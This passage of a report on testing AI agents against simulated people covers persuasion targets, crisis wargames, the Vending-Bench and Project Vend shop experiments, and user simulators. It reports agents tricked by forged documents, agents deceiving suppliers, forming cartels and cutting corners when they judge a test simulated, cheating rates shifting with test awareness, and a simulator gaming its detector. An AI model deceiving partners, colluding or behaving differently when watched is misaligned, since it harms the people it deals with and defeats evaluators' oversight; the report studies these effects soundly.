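| Plain prompt with the network described | 64.2 |

The last row shows that telling a model about the structure of its beliefs did nothing to make it follow that structure. But the scores measure whether another language model rates a conversation as human, and a target can sound human and still give the wrong result, as simulated customers can.

In a second check, which compared outcomes, Moore and colleagues asked 76 people about one claim and beliefs related to it. They then replayed these people's conversations to the simulated targets and measured how far the targets' final beliefs and belief changes were from those of people who had started in a similar position. The average error was 0.143 for the network, 0.145 for both plain targets and 0.151 when another person served as the prediction. The network hardly improves on a plain prompt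 by this measure, and the researchers treat the result as a pilot.

A target can have a lower error than the human one without being better than human. If people's beliefs follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error about 30% smaller than using another random person's belief as the guess. A target that varies too little can therefore do very well on this check.

One part of the design also fits the human data poorly. In both data sets the researchers analysed, people were less persuaded when the persuader appealed more to authority, yet one of the three types of simulated target responds to authority alone. The human finding is only a correlation, and in the researchers' own data it comes from 32 people. Still, it shows why the network needs testing with several persuaders and real listeners before anyone can trust its ranking. So far, only GPT-5 has played the persuader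 with people.

### What moves real listeners

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest direct evidence, from 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, leading models shifted opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than the models.

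The models' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers held a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. The effect of quantity may help to explain why o3 did so much better with people than with the bot. o3 tended to reveal many facts, which hurt it with a bot that weighed each one against its values but may impress people. However, the two situations differ, because the models in this study never had to hold back facts that favoured another option.

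Another experiment resembles MakeMePay but uses human listeners and an honest cause instead of a con. After a conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Nobody has run the same model through both tests under matching conditions, so MakeMePay's error as a measure of how well models persuade people is unknown. A model that scores near zero on MakeMePay because it refuses to play a con artist may still be an excellent fundraiser.

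The effect on real listeners can also fade after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policy questions again, typically ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. All the simulated targets described above report their beliefs or choices immediately, so their scores measure only the short-term effect.

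Instead of using a simulated target, a tester could have a model read real conversations and estimate how far each person moved. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,035 people who had asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, in many cases while it was pursuing a hidden aim. Four models' estimates correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Their root mean square error was 20 to 22 points, compared with about 22 for always guessing the average change. On average, GPT-4o's estimates were slightly too low and Llama 3.1's were slightly too high, so the direction of the error would depend on the model chosen.

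Persuasion can also build up over days, which a game of 15 or 30 turns can't test. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues had 22 people chat for a week with two partners. The participants believed both were human, but one was a language model. They complied with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the human operators', and they trusted the model more (p = 0.007). With so few participants, the size of the gap is uncertain, and the study did not compare them with simulated targets. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that a model is harmless because it got little money out of a suspicious target in one short conversation.

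## A crisis wargame played by experts and by simulated teams

Some counterparts are teams that must agree among themselves before they act, such as a company's board or a government in a crisis. Governments study such teams with wargames, in which people play officials or commanders and decide how to respond as a scenario develops. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that there are no nuclear wars between states to observe, so researchers put people into imagined ones to see how they use their judgment. Researchers learn much of what they do from how and why the players reached a decision, so organisers question the players afterwards.

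Disagreement among the players is especially useful. In War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames*, the retired US Army strategist Thomas Nagle argues that a single adviser controls how a leader sees a problem, while several advisers with different biases, arguing in front of the leader, expose the weaknesses in one another's proposals. He therefore wants the people running a game to record every disagreement that debate fails to settle, because those points need further study. In the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, the general commanding the weaker side quickly sank 19 US ships. The commander he had embarrassed later set up more than 20 "red teams" to challenge their own side's plans.

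### One crisis, 48 human teams and three models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a crisis game in 48 teams, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams playing the same game. All three models are now several generations old. The experts never played with or against the models, so the study compares their choices but doesn't show how an AI agent would score against either.

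In the scenario, small Chinese militia vessels are harassing an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The players act as senior officials advising the president. In the first move, they choose among seven orders, ranging from holding fire at all costs to letting a new AI defence system pick targets and shoot by itself. By the second move, the system has mistakenly killed Chinese fishermen, regardless of what the team recommended, and the players choose among 14 responses, such as diplomacy, cyber operations or an attack. They can select several actions in each move. The researchers varied the system's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China then tried to escalate or to maintain the status quo.

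For each simulated game, a single model read the briefing and a description of six team members. It wrote the whole team's discussion, about 1,050 words per move, and then stated the team's choices. In each configuration tested, ten simulated teams each played all eight versions of the scenario, for a total of 80 games.

Overall, the simulated teams' choices looked much like the experts'. When Lamparth and colleagues reduced the 21 choices in each game to a point on a plane, the human and simulated games overlapped considerably. But the plane also had to separate both kinds of game from randomly generated ones, so it could easily hide smaller differences between people and models, which a comparison of individual actions shows better.

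| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by experts | Scenario changes with the same effect as on experts | Aggressive in move two after de-escalating in move one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 2 of 3 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 3 of 3 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 3 of 3 | 86% |

The remaining differences showed no consistent lean toward war or peace. In the first move, all three models ordered the fleet to hold fire unless fired upon more often than experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let the AI system choose targets for a human to fire at. In the second move, all three favoured increasing weapons production at home. GPT-3.5 also favoured calling up civilian reserves, GPT-4 favoured domestic intelligence work, and GPT-4o favoured covert operations.

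The counts of matching actions use a loose standard, because an action counts as matching whenever the difference between the human and simulated rates is not statistically significant. If half of the teams choose an action, the two rates can differ by about 18 percentage points and still count as a match.

### Why the newer models matched fewer actions

A model can understand the crisis better than its predecessor and still have strong preferences that experts don't share, so matching how often experts choose each action is not a test of ability. The share of games in which GPT-4 chose to "defend" was 42 percentage points higher than for GPT-3.5. The share was 31 points higher for using cyber operations and 52 points lower for calling up the reserves. Lamparth and colleagues attribute such preferences to the models' training text and to post-training, but they did not test this explanation.

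The results don't show that GPT-3.5 was the best substitute for an expert. It was the only player, human or simulated, whose choices depended on the crew's training. It also opened fire on the Chinese vessels more often than either newer model, by 23 points, and did so more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. Restraint in GPT-4's first move lowered the chance of aggression in its second by about as much as it did for the experts, a closer match than the other models achieved.

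### Teams that hardly argue

Lamparth and colleagues describe the simulated discussions as a "farcical harmony". Each member usually spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the others. In one discussion written by GPT-4, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposes letting the AI system fire by itself. The next speaker urges caution, two more suggest milder options, and the chair announces that the team is converging on those, without the Vice Chairman ever defending his proposal. Telling the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion did not help. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, and the researchers expected more capable models to reduce the problem.

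Writing even a shallow discussion first made the models more aggressive than when they were asked for a decision directly, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts. But it also made all three models choose more actions per game, which took them further from the experts. A tester who changes only the length of the discussion may therefore get a noticeably different counterpart.

By contrast, changing the members' age, gender or professional background had no significant effect on any action. Lamparth and colleagues also described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath, and still found no significant difference in either move with any model. A tester who used such a team to simulate a hostile government would in effect be testing the agent against the ordinary team.

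This insensitivity may come more from the set-up than from the models. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a wargame in which six people chose AI assistants with personas such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Tactician. The assistants ran on GPT-4o, one of the models in the 2024 study, and responded distinctively. In an earlier trial with a much smaller model, personalised assistants had behaved surprisingly alike. Each assistant had one character and one person to advise, whereas the pacifists and sociopaths in the 2024 study were characters in a script about officials following a president's orders. However, the paper reports only impressions and a few examples, and an assistant that suggests aggressive options when asked for military ones might not choose them itself.

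Giving every team member a separate model does not by itself produce disagreement. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, with one agent for each participant, starting from that person's own answer. The simulated groups still reached full agreement more often than the human ones, by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, but the gap was just as large among groups matched for participation. When Shao changed the puzzle so that the models could not use a memorised answer, the reasoning-mode groups agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. This result is a reason to doubt that better reasoning will make simulated teams argue more.

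Simulated participants' opinions also converge too fast in political discussion. In 20 four-person groups in *DEBATE* (2025), disagreement in public posts fell twice as much among simulated participants as among people, and disagreement in private opinions fell three times as much. The model was small, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that models used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people.

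### What this could do to an agent's score

No agent played against the teams in the 2024 study, so we can only infer what its results mean for a test. The main danger is that simulated teams behave correctly on average but leave out rare responses, much as simulated players in guessing games make similar guesses.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose we rate each team's response from 0 (mild) to 10 (extreme). Nine out of ten human teams respond at 2 and the tenth launches a strike, rated 8, so the average is 2.6. Simulated teams all respond at 2 or 3 and also average 2.6. A tested agent playing the rival government can keep up its harassment or back off. If it continues, it gains 10 points when the team holds back and loses 200 when the team strikes. If it backs off, it gets 0.

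Harassment earns 10 points every time against the simulated teams, but it averages −11 against people, because it earns 10 points 90% of the time and loses 200 the other 10%. The reckless agent therefore scores higher than the cautious one in the test but lower in reality, even though the simulated teams' average exactly matches that of people.

The published comparison could not have detected such a gap if the response were somewhat rarer. If two of the 48 human teams chose an action and none of the 80 simulated teams did, the difference would not be statistically significant, so the comparison would count the action as a match. The human sample is also small enough that a response one expert team in 50 would give has a 38% chance of never appearing in it.

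If simulated team members argue less than real ones, an agent's score could be too low or too high. A divided team may stall, or change course because one member wavers. An agent that is good at finding and persuading that member would score too low against a simulated team that agrees at once. An agent that needs a quick, clear answer would have an easier time with the simulated team than with a real one.

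### Wargames with people since 2024

No later study with human participants has tested newer models in the same game. The closest is *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), which compared six newer models with groups of MBA students in four simulated crises. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The table shows how often each model chose the same action as the students.

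| Model | Round 1 (63 choices) | Round 2 (45 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each choice had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The better models did well against that baseline in the first round, but none clearly beat it in the second. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis grows more complicated.

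Simpler explanations in the study's design may account for at least part of the fall in agreement. The students discussed the results of round one before choosing again, while each model gave its choices for both rounds in a single answer. The scenario with the highest agreement, a wildfire, had only one round, so it raised only the first-round figures. The models were also prompted to act as a geopolitical analyst deciding for every country, not as a group of students representing one. No second group of students made the same choices, so nobody knows how often two human groups would have agreed.

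Simulated groups do better on a looser standard, which is whether they react to a change in a foreign-policy problem in the same direction as human groups. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, with changes such as having a proposal come from an adversary. Some groups decided as equals, and others advised a leader who made the final choice. Groups simulated with GPT-4o shifted in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons. Guessing would do at least that well 11% of the time, so the group result is only modest evidence by itself. A simulation can also predict the direction of the average change but miss the one team in ten that would start a war.

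*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which 15 military representatives of NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0, in a dispute over a drilling platform in Norwegian waters. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the United Nations and released staged footage of the boarding. Some of the representatives wanted to keep pushing, while others feared a public defeat. NATO could act jointly only if a majority agreed within 30 minutes, so dividing the players gave Russia a strategic advantage. An agent that is good at dividing its opponents might gain little from that skill against a simulated alliance whose members never argue.

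The representatives and outside experts on Russia found the model's play coherent but too rational and measured. The model never made a direct nuclear threat or reacted disproportionately. An agent whose plans depend on a proportionate reply could therefore look safer than it is when tested against this simulated Russia. Wolfe partly blames the prompt, which penalised escalation and didn't describe how Russia's leader makes decisions. Nobody played Russia in a matching human game, so this assessment is based on expert opinion.

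Simulated leaders can also be aggressive in a different set-up. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three newer models play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. Panda and Reddie report that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and suspect that they learned from strategic writing that discusses threats far more than backing down. No people played, so we can't tell from this figure how far the models departed from human judgment. Still, a tester can't assume that a simulated government will be too cautious, as ChatGPT's Russia seemed to the experts, or too aggressive.

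## Running a shop: Vending-Bench and Project Vend

A shopkeeper deals with suppliers and customers for months, and either may try to cheat her. The startup Andon Labs has tested AI agents as shopkeepers in a simulation called Vending-Bench and in real shops. The best early agents made money in the simulation, but the first one to run a real shop lost money. Co-founder Lukas Petersson mainly blames the customers for the loss.

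### A vending machine whose customers are an equation

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine with 12 slots, which costs $2 a day to operate. The agent can search the web, send and read email, check its stock and bank balance, and keep notes. A second AI agent does the physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. Each action advances the clock by five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, with unsold stock counted at its wholesale price.

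The suppliers are simulated people in this report's sense. The agent looks up real wholesalers and emails them. GPT-4o writes the replies, using web information about what each firm sells.

The customers are an equation. GPT-4o chooses three numbers for each product and the program then keeps them: a reference price, a base level of daily sales, and an elasticity, which says how strongly sales react to the price. The rule is roughly

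sales = base sales × [1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price] × adjustments

The program adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, then adds random noise and caps sales at the machine's stock. Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2, base sales of 10 cans and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, 20% more, it sells 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7 cans on an average day.

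In Vending-Bench, the agent learns each morning what it has sold, and the paper describes no way for a customer to contact it. An agent that would give a discount to anyone who asked therefore loses nothing by it in this test. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reported that "other AI bots acted as customers" in the simulation, but the paper doesn't support this.

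Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original test, with an average of $2,217.93 over five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $906.86, and GPT-4o finished with $335.46, less than it started with. One person who played for five hours got through 67 simulated days and ended with $844.05. Claude's runs lasted about 120 days on average, so part of its lead over the person came from playing longer. Per simulated day, the person gained about $5 and Claude about $14.

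Every model also had runs that went badly wrong, usually because it lost track of its own business. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived and failed to stock the machine. It declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson expect people to be far more consistent, but they had only one human run. When they asked that person about bankruptcy, the person thought it very unlikely.

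### Claude keeps a shop at Anthropic

In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and named the agent Claudius. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs' staff restocked it and played the wholesaler, though the agent didn't know that. The customers were Anthropic employees, who could message Claudius on Slack, a workplace chat service.

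Claudius lost money, and many of the mistakes Anthropic describes depended on customers being able to talk to it. Employees coaxed it into handing out discount codes, and it let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When employees began ordering metal cubes, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, so it sold them at a loss. When someone questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all customers were staff, Claudius announced it would abolish discounts, then brought them back within days.

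Claudius also made mistakes that it could have made without any conversation. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, and it kept charging $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where employees could get it for free.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used the newer models Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Its instructions also required it to check costs and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

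Anthropic also put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled, so Anthropic suspects that the business improved despite Cash's management.

Staff still found ways to exploit it. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in bulk in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In a vote on what to call the boss, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. Claudius eventually announced that Mihir was the elected head of the business.

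It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the agent. Anthropic admits that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. In the earlier notation, V(agent, D) rose, but both the agent and the population D had changed.

### The same shopkeeper among journalists

Anthropic offered the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom in November 2025 because its own staff had lost interest in tricking Claudius. Joanna Stern's account of the three-week trial, republished by To Vima, covers the setups from both phases.

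The first version of Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a handful of people were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. All prices went to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

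The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, refused such requests for a while. The journalist behind the Soviet story then produced forged papers in which a board of directors suspended Seymour Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted the papers and made everything free again.

The second version had mostly stopped losing money among Anthropic's bored employees, but it gave away its stock to journalists who were trying to break it. This comparison is more informative than any between the simulation and a real shop, because the agent's design stayed roughly the same while the people changed. The journalists' hostility may explain the difference, but Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggest that the long conversations may have filled up the model's working memory, so that it lost track of its instructions. Less hostile customers could also fill it up if there were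 enough of them.

Neither the employees nor the journalists resembled ordinary shoppers. Both groups were far less cooperative, whereas τ-bench's simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones. Anthropic concedes that its employees "are not entirely typical customers", since they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. The journalists were invited to do the same and risked nothing by trying.

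But it would be wrong to dismiss the losses for that reason. If a hostile customer could only cheat the shop out of one item, the damage would be proportional to the number of such customers, and a test full of them would greatly exaggerate it. In the newsroom, one person's success set the price to zero for everyone. What matters then is whether anyone at all succeeds. If each customer independently has a probability q of trying a trick that works, the chance that at least one of n customers brings down the prices is

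1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at one in a thousand, the chance is 7% for 70 customers but 63% for 1,000. A shop with many polite customers can therefore run the same risk as a newsroom with a few dozen rude ones. Testing an agent with hostile customers is a better way to estimate whether it would stay in business for a year than how much it would earn on a normal day, which such tests estimate poorly.

### Shops open to the public

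Andon Labs had also put machines in other offices. By August 2025 it had seven, mostly at AI companies and similar firms, with more than $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 it moved on to customers at least some of whom hadn't come to test an AI.

According to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*, Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 10 April under Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna hires staff, orders stock and sets prices, and human attendants do the physical work. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects press reports from September. By then, Luna's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000, though some of the difference presumably went on stock and fitting out the shop. The shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. One reporter who visited on a sunny afternoon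 found no customers, despite plenty of foot traffic in the area, and a stock of board games, fancy soap dispensers and random paperbacks.

Luna lost money because people didn't want what it sold, not because anyone tricked it. Vending-Bench is badly suited to finding this weakness, because GPT-4o's guess about a product determines the demand for it. The reports also show how hard it is to credit a real shop's results to the agent. One attendant said it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist.

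A café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona seems to have had a better start, judging by PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona's mistakes were again in purchasing. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the 120 eggs that Mona ordered even though the café had no stove. When staff pointed this out, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, but they thought the eggs would explode in it.

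The newest project, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has AI models invent businesses and compete for profit from real buyers. In early December 2026, each business had at most a handful of sales, and all were losing money. One, a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503. It is too early to rank models by these results, but they show one practical problem with replacing simulated customers with the public, which is that few people may buy anything.

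### How much of the gap is due to the customers?

Petersson told PYMNTS in 2025 that the real world is generally more complex, but that the biggest reason the agent did poorly was that human customers could interact with it. The discounts, the free cubes and the newsroom trial all fit this explanation.

Comparing the simulated and real results can't establish his explanation, because almost everything else differed too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best simulated results, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the office shop, with different tools. In the office, Claudius also took special orders for things it had never sold, which is harder than restocking drinks. The simulated score was an average of five runs, while the real result came from one. The human baseline came from the simulation. No person ran the office shop, so we don't know whether a competent human would have made money there with free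 drinks available in a nearby fridge.

A cleaner test would keep the model, the tools and the shop the same, and open the chat to customers only in alternate weeks. Another would use the simulation but let customers write to the agent. If scores fell sharply when customers could write to the agent, Petersson's explanation would look right, and the size of the fall would indicate how much it accounts for.

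By June 2026 the office machine had improved so much that Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he didn't think humans could do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the current simulation, about four times the best model's score in September. If both judgments are right, agents now lag further behind people in the simulation than on the real machine, the reverse of the original gap. But Petersson gave no figures for a human-run machine, and the $63,000 is an estimate of what a strategy would earn, not a result a person has achieved.

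The same article describes another trial by journalists, in which about 25 from Fortune had an Andon Labs agent buy supplies for a conference. One of them forged a letter on hotel letterhead telling the agent to treat a forbidden request as official, and the agent rejected it. This is encouraging after the newsroom's forged board papers, but one letter is a much weaker attack than weeks of pressure. The number of requests did cause trouble. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded things as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before.

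### Suppliers who cheat

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee, runs for a full simulated year and scores the agent on its final bank balance. The company added problems it had encountered with its real machines. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices or promise one thing and deliver another, and honest ones negotiate hard. Deliveries come late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers can write at any time to demand refunds.

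Gullible agents do worse under these changes. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Andon Labs found GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier that had already gone out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. Weakness against hostile agents was also one reason Claude Opus 4.8 scored below the older Opus 4.7, according to a post about Anthropic's report on the model, which Backlist reproduces.

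Still, most of the dishonesty in the new version comes from suppliers, although customers did the damage at Anthropic and in the newsroom by flattering the agent, inventing rules and forging documents. A demand for a refund is a mild version of this. An agent might learn to distrust a wholesaler's price list and still believe an employee who says that the board has abolished payment.

GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428, followed by Claude Opus 5 ($11,182), Grok 4.7 ($10,537) and Claude Opus 5.5 ($9,235). The three newcomers all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments, and Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed on.

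Such conduct could inflate scores. A real wholesaler who isn't paid can stop deliveries, warn other firms or go to court. If the simulated wholesalers respond less severely, Vending-Bench 2 overstates what a dishonest agent would earn. The error would be largest for the agents that cheat most, so it could reverse a ranking.

### When the agent suspects that nobody is real

So far the agent's behavior has been a given and only the counterparts have changed. But an agent that thinks its suppliers and customers are fake may treat them differently. Write A-test for the agent as it acts in the simulation and A-use for the same agent as it acts in a real shop. The full error is then

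V(A-test, stand-ins) − V(A-use, people) = [V(A-test, stand-ins) − V(A-test, people)] + [V(A-test, people) − V(A-use, people)].

The first bracket is the error from unrealistic counterparts. The second remains even if the counterparts are perfect copies of people, as long as the agent can tell some other way that it's in a test.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives examples of such suspicion. Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". It called fixing prices with competitors unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but proposed it later in the same run. In further business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. According to Radio Royal, Andon Labs had told reporters in February that Opus 4.6 had probably worked out that it was in a simulation.

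This behavior has possible explanations other than suspicion. Under its instructions, only the agent's bank balance counts, which gives it a reason to cheat whether or not its victims are real. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, although the insurer would have been as simulated as the customers. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the most harmful. The misconduct was also not especially profitable, since Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every setting.

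Suspicion seems to have lowered Claude Fable 5.2's score. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, the model recalled from the published paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question, and it suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly and finished 12th. The report doesn't establish that suspicion caused the caution, but if it did, the test underestimates what the model would earn with suppliers it believed were real.

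Its suspicions were also partly right, since the public description of the test lists dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and complaints. Andon Labs added these to make the simulation more realistic, but they may also have made it easier to recognise as a test. Making the simulated suppliers more humanlike wouldn't do much to stop a model that has read the paper from recognising the test.

Outside the shop, knowing about a test can improve behavior. In a quick and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tempted models to cheat on a task. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Testers therefore can't assume that suspicion always makes an agent look better than it is, or always worse.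 The direction may depend on whether the agent thinks the test is about profit or honesty.

Developers have begun to measure how often this happens, but less is known about its effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed, in direction or size.

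In a 2026 talk, Petersson named two remedies: more realistic simulations and real-world testing (AI Engineer, 2026). Real-world testing doesn't fully remove the problem, because a real shop can look fake. Claudius's wholesaler was really Andon Labs, and its customers sent it forged documents and absurd requests. According to TechFeed, Petersson thinks nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. An agent that mistakes a real shop for a simulation might skip a refund owed to a real customer.

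## Attempts to build more human stand-ins

More realistic simulations, one of Petersson's two remedies, require more realistic simulated people. Most researchers try to create these people from records of real conversations, either by training a model on what people wrote or by describing a real person in the prompt. Both methods make them sound more human, but researchers have tested much less often whether the simulated people also react to an unfamiliar agent as real people would.

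### Training on the other half of the conversation

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8B to write the user's half of a conversation rather than the assistant's. They used 384,336 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and ChatGPT, and held some back for testing. For each conversation, GPT-4o summarised what the person wanted but left out the details, because a model that receives every detail tends to copy it out. UserLM-8B then learned to write each of the person's messages from the summary and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker where the person had stopped.

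Two of the paper's tests help explain why a better assistant need not be a better simulated user. In the first, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the weaker GPT-4o-mini and 94% for UserLM-8B. In the second, the assistant suggests a different topic. GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time and UserLM-8B 95%. An assistant should generally answer questions and accept suggestions, but a person who wants something has to keep pressing for it. Naous and colleagues also got better results when they started from a model without post-training.

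GPT-4o, as the assistant on maths and programming tasks, scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not compare it with results from people on the same tasks. UserLM-8B conveyed only about 76% of the required information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands of its own. It may therefore have caused some of the assistant's failures. In the customer-service study with 451 people, the agent's success rate was too low when UserLM-8B played the user.

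Its successor, UserLM-2.0, also learned by trial and error. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, rewarded it for conveying every part of its task and for being classified as real by a detector trained to tell real users from simulated ones. They count a conversation as valid if the simulated user covers at least 80% of the task, ends the conversation, avoids basic errors such as copying out its instructions, and is classified as real by at least one of three detectors.

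| User | Valid conversations, all tasks | Tasks with one part | Tasks with seven parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.7% | 35% | 0% |
| UserLM-8B | 13.0% | 50% | 0% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 46.2% | 91% | 13% |
| Real people | 80.2% | 88% | 82% |

UserLM-2.0 is a large improvement, but it still fails at most complicated tasks. The training also showed that a simulator can easily learn to score well on a measure of naturalness without becoming natural. When the researchers kept the detector fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it by sending fewer, much longer messages. That version fooled at least one of the three test detectors in only 11% of conversations, compared with 42% for a version that had no reward for naturalness.

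Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps, which helped a great deal but did not fully solve the problem. A detector trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave the model's conversations an average 9% chance of being real, down from 25% before the trial-and-error stage. The researchers also trained and tested the model with only one assistant, Qwen3.5-9B, so how it would respond to a very different one is unknown.

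### Borrowing a real person's habits

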